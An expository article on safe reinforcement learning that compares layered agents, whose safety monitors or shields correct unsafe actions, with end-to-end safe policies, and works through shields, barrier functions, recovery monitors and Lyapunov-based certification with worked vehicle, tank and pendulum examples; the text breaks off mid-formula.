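# Layered and end-to-end safe agents in reinforcement learning, and safety monitors that are removed as the agent learns

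## Two ways to make a learning agent safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a robot's surroundings or a chessboard, is called its environment. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also respect limits, such as never hitting a pedestrian, while they learn, once they are in use, or both. Engineers have two main designs. They can place a separate safety monitor between the agent's learned behaviour and its environment to correct dangerous actions before they take effect, or they can train a single policy whose own actions are safe. A third design starts with the monitor and removes it as the agent learns.

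### Learning by trial and error

At each discrete time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ, a description of the situation, and picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) contrast reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the learner works from examples that experts provide. Reinforcement learning suits problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. In their example, chess, everyone knows what a win looks like, and the agent finds the moves by playing.

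The usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where E is the average over the runs that the policy produces and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple example, a vehicle drives straight towards a wall. The state is its distance h from the wall in metres, the action is its speed v in metres per second, and each step lasts 0.1 s, so the next distance is h − 0.1v. The safety constraint is that h never falls below zero. If the reward grows with speed, it conflicts with this constraint.

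An agent that starts out knowing nothing about a wall can learn about it only by driving into it. This is an example of the exploration problem. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as the need to collect data that improve the agent's understanding of the world, even when doing so earns less in the short term. A bad experiment in a board game loses one game, but on a physical machine it can wreck expensive hardware or put people in danger, as *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) points out.

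An agent can still be dangerous after it stops exploring. A fully trained agent may drive too fast because it was rewarded for speed. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms do not guarantee that an agent will satisfy its constraints, either during training or after deployment.

### A budget for the whole run, or a limit at every step

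The standard formalism leaves the reward alone and adds a second number to each step, a cost C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). In a constrained Markov decision process the agent maximises J(π) among those policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

The set-up above, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, is called a Markov decision process. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A budget suits this case because energy use adds up over a journey.

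Collisions are different. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods that deal with such cases, describe a robot holding a glass. The robot may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. One early release is irreversible, however careful the robot was up to then. The survey's framework for this is the state-wise constrained Markov decision process, which requires

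C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for every step t

in every run that the policy can produce. For the vehicle, C can be the next distance with its sign reversed, with the limit w set to zero.

A policy can meet a budget on expected total cost and break a limit on the cost of each step, or the reverse. Suppose a robot crosses a room in 100 steps, each step inside a marked zone costs 1, and there is no discounting. In nine runs out of ten the robot goes round the zone, and in the tenth it cuts through and spends five steps inside. The expected total cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the policy meets a budget of d = 1 but fails a state-wise limit of w = 0. The budget is probably the sensible test if the zone is wet paint, but not if it is the edge of a stairwell. Discounting makes the budget less sensitive to late costs, because with γ = 0.99 a cost of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total. In the reverse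 case, a car that may use 2 units of energy per step and uses 1 in each of 100 steps never breaks its limit, but it runs out of power if the battery holds 60.

In theory, one can turn the state-wise constraint into a budget. *FISAR* (2020) describes how to do this by assigning 1 to each step that breaks the limit and 0 to every other step, then setting the budget to zero. Because these values are never negative, their average is zero only if a violation has no chance of occurring. However, Zhao and colleagues report that in practice, standard algorithms for the budget problem still produce violations even with a budget of zero.

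Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, translate in the opposite direction, expressing a budget as a series of per-step limits, each equal to what remains of the budget at that point. They also regard per-step constraints as the easier kind to handle, in theory and in experiments, while Zhao and colleagues count them among the most challenging in the field. The two judgements may be about different tasks, since it is simple to compare one step's cost with a limit but hard to ensure that no later step will break the limit, particularly for an agent with no model of its environment.

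A third kind of requirement, between the average and the absolute, is that the agent must stay in safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The robot in the room does so with probability 0.9. Mestres and colleagues point out that this constraint is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost, although a suitably chosen budget can imply it. This is because the chance of ever entering the zone cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent there (0.1 against 0.5 for the robot), an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use in one of their proofs. A tight enough budget on those steps therefore also limits the chance of entering, but the limit is crude and can exclude policies that would have been acceptable.

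Probabilities are also used because certainty is often unattainable. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strictly satisfying the constraint at every step impractical in a random environment, where the cost of a single step may have no upper bound. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a still looser definition that limits the expected cost of each step, which a policy with rare but severe violations can satisfy. Readers therefore need the formula to tell whether a claim of state-wise safety means always, almost always, or on average at each step.

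### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

Training produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Zhao and colleagues divide the literature by whether every policy in the sequence must satisfy the state-wise constraint (safety during training) or only the final one (safety after convergence). Under safety after convergence, the vehicle may hit the wall any number of times during training.

The weaker demand is easier to meet. Methods that aim for it mostly steer the policy with soft penalties, need fewer assumptions about how the environment works, and let the agent visit unsafe states and learn from them. According to Zhao and colleagues, these methods usually have no theoretical guarantee. Safety from the first step often requires a good deal of prior knowledge, because the method has to rule out actions that the agent has never tried. It also restricts exploration, so the agent may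 earn less reward than it otherwise could.

How much this matters depends on where the training happens. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, trained the controllers of a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, where a crash harms nobody, and then ran the robot among people and obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Wachi and colleagues observe that learning from a fixed set of recorded data also removes the risk of training. An agent that must learn on the real system cannot avoid the risk in either way. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples.

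### With a monitor or without one

In the layered agent that Zhao and colleagues describe, an upper layer, the task policy, proposes an action to earn reward, and a lower layer, the safety monitor, checks the proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. An intervention is a step on which the executed action, the one that reaches the environment, differs from the proposed one. In the vehicle example, the task policy proposes a speed and the monitor lowers it when the wall is too near. Monitors are also called "shields" or "safety filters", among other names, depending on how engineers construct them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes the ideal filter as one that changes the proposed action only when necessary to avert a catastrophic failure.

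An end-to-end agent is a single policy with no second layer. The policy outputs a speed, and the vehicle drives at that speed. Any safety has to come from training, for example through a penalty that grows for as long as the agent exceeds its limit, as in Lagrangian methods.

Twelve of the eighteen methods that Zhao and colleagues tabulate are layered, including eight of the eleven that aim for safety during training. This is roughly what one would expect, because a monitor with a good model of the environment can stop bad actions from the start of training, when the task policy is still close to random.

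Mestres and colleagues grant that the filter in a layered design can guarantee the safety of the combined system, but object that it does not address how to find the best policy under the constraint. Zhao and colleagues add that the monitor distorts the reward signal, which makes it hard for the task policy to improve. In *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) argue that end-to-end methods lack safety guarantees, and that layered methods with guarantees are prone to break when the dynamics change even modestly.

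The line between these categories is not always clear. The title of a 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues begins "End-to-end safe reinforcement learning", but its well-known method corrects the policy's actions with a separate controller, and Zhao and colleagues class it as layered. They also list it under safety after convergence, while Wachi and colleagues credit it with safety during training as well. The two groups probably differ in how far they rely on the method's assumptions. Its guarantee requires dynamics of a known form and a learned model with correct estimates of its own errors.

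The word "hierarchical" is more confusing. The survey uses it for the layered design, as do Xiao and colleagues and He and colleagues, but hierarchical reinforcement learning is also a large, separate field concerned with agents that learn and act at several levels of abstraction. In the common two-tier version, which *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a high-level policy selects an option, a piece of behaviour that lasts several steps, and a low-level policy picks the individual actions that carry it out. Neither level need have anything to do with safety. The upper level also directs the lower one, whereas in a layered safe agent the lower level can override the upper.

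Gorbov and colleagues train a safety-seeking agent that is hierarchical in the usual sense. A high-level policy sets a subgoal every few steps, a low-level policy steers towards it, and the training of both discourages unsafe states. Because safety comes from training and not from a layer that overrules actions, the agent would probably count as end-to-end in the survey's scheme.

The term "layered" avoids the ambiguity of "hierarchical", which He and colleagues use in two senses in *Agile But Safe*. They criticize "hierarchical" systems that separate route planning from leg control, and they call their own controller end-to-end because its output goes directly to the joints. Later they align the whole system with "hierarchical" safe reinforcement learning, because a recovery policy takes over when the main policy is likely to fail.

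### Taking the monitor away

Zhao and colleagues mention the third design at the start of their survey's section on end-to-end agents that are safe during training. They say an approach could guard the agent with a monitor at first and "gradually remove the monitor as learning progresses", but they place all such approaches outside the survey's scope and name no example.

An agent whose safety monitor is removed as it learns is layered when training starts and end-to-end when it finishes, so it fits neither category. If the approach worked, it would provide protection early in training, when the policy is at its worst, and leave a single policy that needs no monitor.

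The state-wise constraint applies only to executed actions. While the monitor is in place, the vehicle can stay clear of the wall throughout training even if the task policy proposes full speed at every step. A perfect safety record in training therefore reflects the policy and the monitor together, and the policy may never have learned to brake. Whether it learned to brake depends on how the monitor corrected its proposals and how those corrections appeared in its training data.

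## How a monitor corrects the actions of a layered agent

At each time step, the monitor of a layered agent checks the action that the task policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose the vehicle is 5 metres from the wall and the task policy proposes a speed of 60 m/s. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the monitor predicts that the next distance will be 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1, which is a metre beyond the wall. It sends the motors a lower speed, such as 40 m/s, and the vehicle ends the step 1 metre short of the wall. The monitor would have left a proposal of 30 m/s unchanged. The environment then returns the new distance and the reward for driving at 40 m/s, and the learning algorithm records the step.

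Monitors differ in how they judge the action the task policy proposes and in what they do if it is unsafe. They can block it, replace it with the nearest safe action, hand control to a backup policy, or draw another action from the task policy. These corrections require different knowledge about the environment, and the safety guarantee depends on that knowledge being correct.

### Blocking unsafe actions

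*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the task policy. At the start of each step, it lists all the safe actions, and the policy picks one. Many researchers call this action masking. If the vehicle can choose speeds in multiples of 10 m/s and is 5 metres from the wall, the list runs from 0 to 50 m/s, so the policy cannot propose 60 m/s. A post-posed shield comes after the policy, which can propose any action. The shield passes safe actions on and replaces unsafe ones.

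Masking leaves the final choice with the policy, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Two popular algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Overwriting works with any policy, even one that has finished learning, and the policy needs no information about the shield. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), overwriting also often takes less computation than masking, because the shield has to find only one safe action.

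When the policy proposes an unsafe action, there may be many safe ones to replace it with. The basic shield of Alshiekh and colleagues always substitutes the same arbitrary one, so a vehicle whose policy proposes an unsafe speed of 60 m/s might come to a halt every time. They suggest that the policy submit a ranking of actions instead. If it ranks 60, 50 and 20 in that order, and only 60 is unsafe, the shield executes 50. The shield chooses an unranked action only if every ranked action is unsafe.

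A poor replacement action can prevent the agent from finishing its task. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles on its route. The agent collided with the obstacles when it had no shield, and when a shield replaced each unsafe move with "stop", it halted in front of them and stayed there.

The paper's own shield checks whether the policy's moves remain safe over the next few steps. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of how much reward each action leads to, updates the copy with simulated moves that the shield has already corrected, and uses it to pick the next action. With a horizon of zero steps, the agent went round in a loop. With a horizon of one, it found the shortest new route. The advantage depends on the task. In a second grid, where a closed gate opened at the third step, the plain "stop" shield did slightly better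 because the agent waited at the gate until it opened.

### Computing which actions are safe

Checking the next distance is enough for the vehicle because it can stop within one step, which most machines cannot do. In another version of the example, distance is measured in whole cells, speed ranges from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the agent can change its speed by at most one before each move. At speed 3 and 2 cells from the wall, the vehicle has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Braking to speed 2 brings it to distance 0, and even if it brakes to speed 1 on the next step, it hits the wall.

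A shield's designers find such states by working backwards. The algorithm that Könighofer and colleagues describe starts with the set of states that violate the specification, which here are the collisions. It then repeatedly adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set. The first round adds distance 0 at speeds 2 and 3, and distance 1 at speed 3. The second round adds distance 2 at speed 3, because the hardest braking leads to distance 0 at speed 2, which is already in the set. The third round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of them. The running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions.

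The environment usually moves too. A drone that flies north past a building may drift east in the wind. The algorithm treats the wind as an opponent in a game. A state is dangerous if, whatever the agent does, some wind could push the drone into the dangerous set. The safe set is therefore also called the winning region. The algorithm ignores how likely each wind is, so the guarantee holds even when an unlikely wind blows.

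Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a 100-litre water tank, where the agent opens and closes the inflow valve. In the model, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve stay in each position for at least three seconds. They write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One clause is G(level < 100), where G means "at every step". The algorithm turns the specification and the model each into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, and combines the two into a game with 602 states.

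The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, which takes a tank at 93 to 99. When the level is very low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could then drain it to 1. Both limits follow from the three-second rule and the flow rates, and are not stated in the specification.

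Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. In their driving experiment, the shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

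### Allowing a small risk

Treating chance as an opponent can rule out every useful action. If there is always some chance, however small, that a gust will push the drone into a building, no route between buildings counts as safe. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model of how likely each outcome is. It allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues computed the shields for their demonstrations with a software tool called TEMPEST.

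In one of these demonstrations, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing a delivery drone, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it learned to fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls and earned more reward.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, the agent can choose action A, which has no risk, or action B, which leads to failure with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole run is also 0.1. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could always switch to A afterwards. But an agent that chooses B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

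Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the present allowance, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the four-step example the agent starts with 0.1. If it chooses B, it reaches failure, which requires an allowance of 1, with probability 0.1, and it reaches the next ordinary state, with allowance q, with probability 0.9:

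0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1

The only solution is q = 0, so after one B the agent must choose A until the end. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent behind this shield keeps its total risk within the limit during and after training. The agent stayed within the limit throughout their experiments, including in a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety.

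### Moving to the nearest safe action

Shields of this kind are suited to a finite list of actions. A speed or a steering angle can take any value in a range, and there a safety filter can change the proposal by only as much as its rule requires. The usual method is projection. The filter executes the action a that solves

minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖²

subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(present state)

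Here h is a control barrier function, which is non-negative on the safe set, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly h may fall. If the next value of h depends linearly on the action, the problem is a quadratic program, with a quadratic quantity to minimise and a linear constraint. Standard software solves these quickly.

For the vehicle, the distance h can itself serve as the barrier function. With η = 0.2, the next h must be at least 0.8h:

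h − 0.1v ≥ 0.8h, so v ≤ 2h

At 5 metres from the wall, the filter allows any speed up to 10 m/s and lowers faster proposals to 10 m/s. The vehicle can never reach the wall, because each step leaves at least 80% of the distance. If it starts at 10 metres and always drives as fast as the rule allows, its distance falls to 8, 6.4 and then 5.12 metres, and it takes 11 steps to come within 1 metre. Here the filter adjusts only speed, so the nearest safe value to a proposal that is too fast is the limit itself. For a car that can brake and steer, the program finds the smallest combined change to braking and steering that keeps the car safe.

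The layered method of Cheng and colleagues, whose paper has "end-to-end" in its title, solves this program when the dynamics are only partly known. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method splits the next state into a known part, f(s) + g(s)a, and an unknown remainder, d(s). A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the uncertainty of each prediction, estimates the remainder, and its estimates improve as the agent collects data.

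Other filters need no equations. The implicit safe set algorithm, which the survey also covers, runs candidate actions through a simulator for one step and searches for a safe action close to the proposed one.

### The price of caution

The rule v ≤ 2h is stricter than it has to be. The vehicle stays safe as long as the next distance is not negative:

h − 0.1v ≥ 0, so v ≤ 10h

At 5 metres this least restrictive rule allows 50 m/s, five times as much as the barrier rule. Whenever the task policy proposes a speed between 2h and 10h, the filter intervenes even though the proposal was safe. Researchers call such a monitor conservative. If reward grows with speed, the agent gives up some reward at every such step. Setting η = 1 turns the barrier rule into the least restrictive one, and η = 0 forbids the vehicle from approaching the wall at all.

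In return, the stricter rule protects against errors in the model. Suppose the vehicle travels 10% further than the model predicts, so that the next distance is h − 0.11v. At a speed of 10h, the next distance is −0.1h, so the vehicle crashes, while at 2h it is 0.78h. The vehicle could travel up to five times as far as predicted before the barrier rule failed. Setting η close to 1 therefore makes sense only if the designer trusts the model.

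Predicting several steps ahead also makes a shield more cautious. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of each of their test grids. A shield that avoids all 25 leaves the agent very little room to move.

The margin can shrink as the agent learns about its environment. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), the filter is a learned policy. For each state, it outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and the system executes the allowed action nearest to the one the agent proposed. For the vehicle, the boundary would be a speed limit.

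Eisele and colleagues train this filter inside a learned model of the environment. The filter receives a reward for every step that avoids failure and the regions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and a penalty discourages it from forbidding more than necessary. At first the model is reliable in only a small region, so the filter is strict. As the filtered agent gathers more data, that region grows, and the next filter can be looser. They report at least a hundredfold reduction in failures during training, compared with established methods, in simulations of a walking robot and of a cart that has to reach a goal while balancing a pole. They acknowledge that the filter protects the agent in the real environment only to the extent that the learned model is accurate.

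### Handing control to a backup policy

A monitor can also switch to another controller. Recovery RL, a 2021 method that Zhao and colleagues summarise, uses recorded data to train a safety critic and a recovery policy before the agent starts on its task. The safety critic estimates how likely an action is to cause a violation in the near future, and the recovery policy is trained to keep that risk as low as possible. While the agent learns its task, the recovery policy's action replaces the agent's whenever the critic estimates that the agent's action is too risky. Zhao and colleagues consider some violations inevitable because the critic is not guaranteed to detect every unsafe action.

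*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses explicit predictions instead of a critic. The method starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. At each step, the monitor predicts what would happen if the system executed the proposed action once and the backup then took over for N steps. For each of these steps, a Gaussian process that has learned the dynamics gives a region that contains the state with high probability. The monitor allows the proposed action if none of the regions includes a safety violation and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup acts. For a vehicle with brakes, the monitor checks that the vehicle could still stop in time after one more step at the proposed speed.

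The argument for safety is that after each accepted proposal, the backup controller can return the system to its invariant set, except with a small probability εₜ. The probability of a failure at any step in the run is at most the sum of the εₜ. In a run of 1,000 steps with εₜ = 0.0001, the sum is 0.1, so the run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process's error estimates are correct and that its predictions roughly follow a normal distribution. The designer must also supply the backup controller and its invariant set.

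Goodall and Belardinelli measured a safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training in all ten test environments. Temporary violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate enough. A monitor is supposed to prevent such failures on a real machine, so the method probably needs some safe data to start from.

In one of the ten environments, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the monitor intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full 1,000 points for doing so, but the task policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and that finding large enough sets for robots like this one is an open problem.

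### Drawing again until a critic accepts

The simplest correction is to ask the task policy for another action. Zhao and colleagues give the rule that Conservative Safety Critics, a 2020 method, uses:

sample a from π(a|s) until Q_C(s, a) ≤ w

Q_C is a safety critic that learns alongside the task policy, and w is the highest risk the designer accepts. Training pushes the critic's risk estimates upwards so that its errors tend to be on the cautious side.

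Resampling always executes an action that the task policy might have chosen anyway, which is not true of projection. But it needs a stochastic policy, because a deterministic one would keep proposing the same rejected action. It can also be slow: if the critic accepts only 1% of the policy's proposals in some state, the monitor needs 100 draws on average, and if the critic accepts none, the loop never ends. Zhao and colleagues add that resampling may reduce the reward. They prefer methods that look for a safe action close to the proposal, such as the Unrolling Safety Layer. It changes the proposal in small steps that lower the critic's estimate until it is within the limit.

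### What each monitor has to know

The table sorts these monitors by the knowledge they rely on. "Certain" means no violation can occur if that knowledge is correct.

| What the designer has | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamics, or a finite model that covers everything the environment can do | Barrier function with known equations; the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues | Certain |
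| Exact probabilities for everything that affects safety | The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Probabilistic: the chance of ever failing stays within a chosen limit |
| A simulator that matches the real system | Implicit safe set algorithm | Certain |
| Dynamics of a known form, with a learned remainder | The filter of Cheng and colleagues | Probabilistic, if the learned part judges its own errors correctly |
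| Learned dynamics and a verified backup policy | The monitor of Goodall and Belardinelli | Probabilistic, once the model is accurate enough |
| Learned dynamics only | The filter of Eisele and colleagues | No formal guarantee for the real system |
| A learned critic | Recovery RL; Conservative Safety Critics | None for individual steps |

The algorithm that trains the policy in Conservative Safety Critics bounds the total cost of a run, but not the cost of each step.

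Zhao and colleagues see a trade-off between strong guarantees and scaling to complex systems. A solid guarantee is fairly easy to derive for a system with simple, known equations but hard to derive for a humanoid or snake-like robot. Methods that work on such robots usually rely on weaker assumptions and come with weaker guarantees. The hopping robot shows that a method can also keep its guarantee on a complicated machine but stop being useful.

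### How monitors fail

The most basic failure is a wrong model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the water tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second instead of the modelled 2, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds of inflow could then bring the total to 102 litres, overflowing the 100-litre tank.

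The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have another weakness in this situation. They only have to work in environments that fit the model, so their construction counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent. After such an observation, the shield treats every action as safe and no longer blocks anything. It would therefore be sensible to add a separate alarm that detects contradictions and stops the system.

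Sometimes there is no safe action to substitute. If this is true in the starting state, no shield exists for the specification, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to relax the safety requirement if possible. If the system leaves the winning region while running, perhaps because of a disturbance missing from the model, the designer needs a fallback, such as braking, landing, or taking the lowest-risk action.

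Excessive caution can cause the same problem. Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall and a truck behind it forces it to drive at 5 m/s or more. The barrier rule allows at most 4 m/s, so the quadratic program has no solution. The least restrictive rule allows up to 20 m/s, so any speed from 5 to 20 m/s would have been safe for that step.

A learned critic can accept unsafe actions or reject safe ones. If it accepts a speed of 12h, the vehicle drives into the wall without any intervention. If it rejects every speed above h, the vehicle moves very slowly. Training can make the first error more dangerous, because if driving faster earns more reward, the task policy will tend to learn to propose the fast speeds that the critic wrongly accepts.

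The last problem is the amount of computation required. Some monitors do most of their computation in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a classical way to compute the largest possible safe set, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Goodall and Belardinelli note. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points in total for two variables and 10²² for the hopping robot's 11 variables.

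Other monitors run at every step, so they have less time for each check. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the uncertainty of their predictions directly because the alternative is to simulate many random runs and count the failures. By the formula they cite, verifying a risk of 0.00001 per step with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 simulated runs for each check. (Their paper says 46,000, which corresponds to a risk of 0.0001.) The computation their own check needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps it looks ahead.

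Monitors can be slow even on small problems. On a grid with a few dozen cells, the predictive shield of Jin and colleagues took 1.15 seconds per step with a horizon of one and 1.76 seconds with a horizon of two. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 23 metres in 1.15 seconds, so a monitor that slow could not keep it from hitting a wall 5 metres away.

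## Single policies that stay safe throughout training

Some methods check a whole policy before running it, whereas a monitor checks actions one at a time while the machine is moving. They run the policy only in states where the check succeeded. The agent starts in a small region that its designers know to be safe, collects data there, and uses the data to show that a larger region is also safe before moving into it. The three methods of this kind that Zhao and colleagues list are the only end-to-end methods in their table that aim for safety during training. They need less prior knowledge than a filter with a hand-made barrier function, but they explore more cautiously.

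### A region that the system cannot leave

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as the ability to recover. A car that has drifted sideways is safe if its policy will bring it back to the middle of the lane. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the policy always steers the system to a chosen goal state without letting it leave the set. Each policy has its own region, so changing the policy can make a safe state unsafe.

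As a simplified example, suppose a motor balances a pole. At each step the pole's lean, x degrees, grows by 20%, and the motor can push it back by at most 1 degree:

next x = 1.2x − push

A full push moves the pole from 4 degrees to 3.8, and further pushes bring it upright. From 6 degrees, a full push leaves it at 6.2, and it falls over. At 5 degrees, the lean grows by as much as the motor can correct, so a policy that pushes as hard as necessary has a region of attraction that covers every lean below 5 degrees.

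Finding this region by simulation would mean running the system forever from every starting state, which is impossible. A Lyapunov function replaces the simulation with a test of a single step. It assigns each state x a value v(x), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For the pole, v(x) = x² works. A level set V(c) contains all the states where v(x) ≤ c. If the policy lowers v at every state in V(c) other than the goal, the system cannot leave the set, because leaving would mean raising v above c, and it eventually reaches the goal. At 4 degrees, a full push lowers v from 16 to 14.44, but at 6 degrees v rises from 36 to 38.44. V(c) is a region of attraction for any c below 25.

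### Certifying a region from data

This test requires the dynamics, which the agent knows only in part. The designers supply an approximate model, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors. Its predictions are precise near the data and vague elsewhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore run the test on a pessimistic estimate of the next value of v:

u(x, a) = v(μ(x, a)) + L β σ(x, a)

Here μ is the predicted next state, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, β sets the width of the margin, and L is the fastest rate at which v can change. The algorithm certifies a level set if u is lower than v(x) everywhere in the set.

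Suppose the agent knows only that the pole's growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3. In the worst case, a full push takes the pole from x to 1.3x − 1 degrees, which is less than x only when x is below 3.33 degrees. The certified region therefore ends at 3.33 degrees, although the true region extends to 5. If new data narrow the range to between 1.15 and 1.25, the certified region grows to 4 degrees.

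A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so the algorithm tests the points of a grid and requires v to fall by an extra margin at each. The margin covers the states between the points. This works only if the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how fast their outputs can change with their inputs. A finer grid needs a smaller margin but more computation.

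### One round of learning

In each round, the algorithm first updates the policy by gradient descent to lower its expected long-run cost, with a penalty for states where the pessimistic estimate of v does not decrease enough. It then finds the largest level set it can certify for the new policy. If this set is smaller than the previous one, the agent can return to the previous policy.

Next, the algorithm chooses a state in the region and an informative action to try there. It considers only pairs for which even the pessimistic estimate of the next state lies in the region, and picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The current policy drives the system to that state, and the agent tries the action and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

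The action can differ from what the policy would have done. If the certified limit is 3.33 degrees and the pole leans by 3 degrees, the agent is allowed to try a push of only 0.7 degrees, because the pole would then lean by 3.2 degrees at worst. It is not allowed to try a push of 0.5 degrees, which could lead to a lean of 3.4. The possible outcomes of a push span 0.2 degrees when the pole leans by 1 degree and 0.6 degrees when it leans by 3, so the agent learns most near the edge of its region.

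Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region in every round lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment leaves it. A single δ covers all of training, whereas the bound on total risk for Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based monitor grows with the number of steps. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an ideal explorer could from the same start if it knew the next value of v to within a chosen error.

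The Lyapunov argument is deterministic, and the guarantee is probabilistic only because it relies on a Gaussian process. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process's error estimates are correct, that the designers have supplied a suitable Lyapunov function, and that the initial policy already returns the system to the goal from some small region.

The policy search in the proof is too hard to compute, so the practical algorithm uses an approximation that keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. Because they fixed β at 2 for faster learning,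 the high-probability guarantee covers each state separately instead of all states together, so the experiment supports the method more than the theorem.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

A command to drive north takes a Mars rover one square north, but the steepness of that square is unknown in advance. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem on a finite grid. It uses Gaussian processes to predict each square's reward and its safety value g(s), which must be at least h. Its algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, lets the agent enter a square only if the square is safe, reachable and returnable.

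A square s counts as safe if some square s′ that the agent has already certified satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

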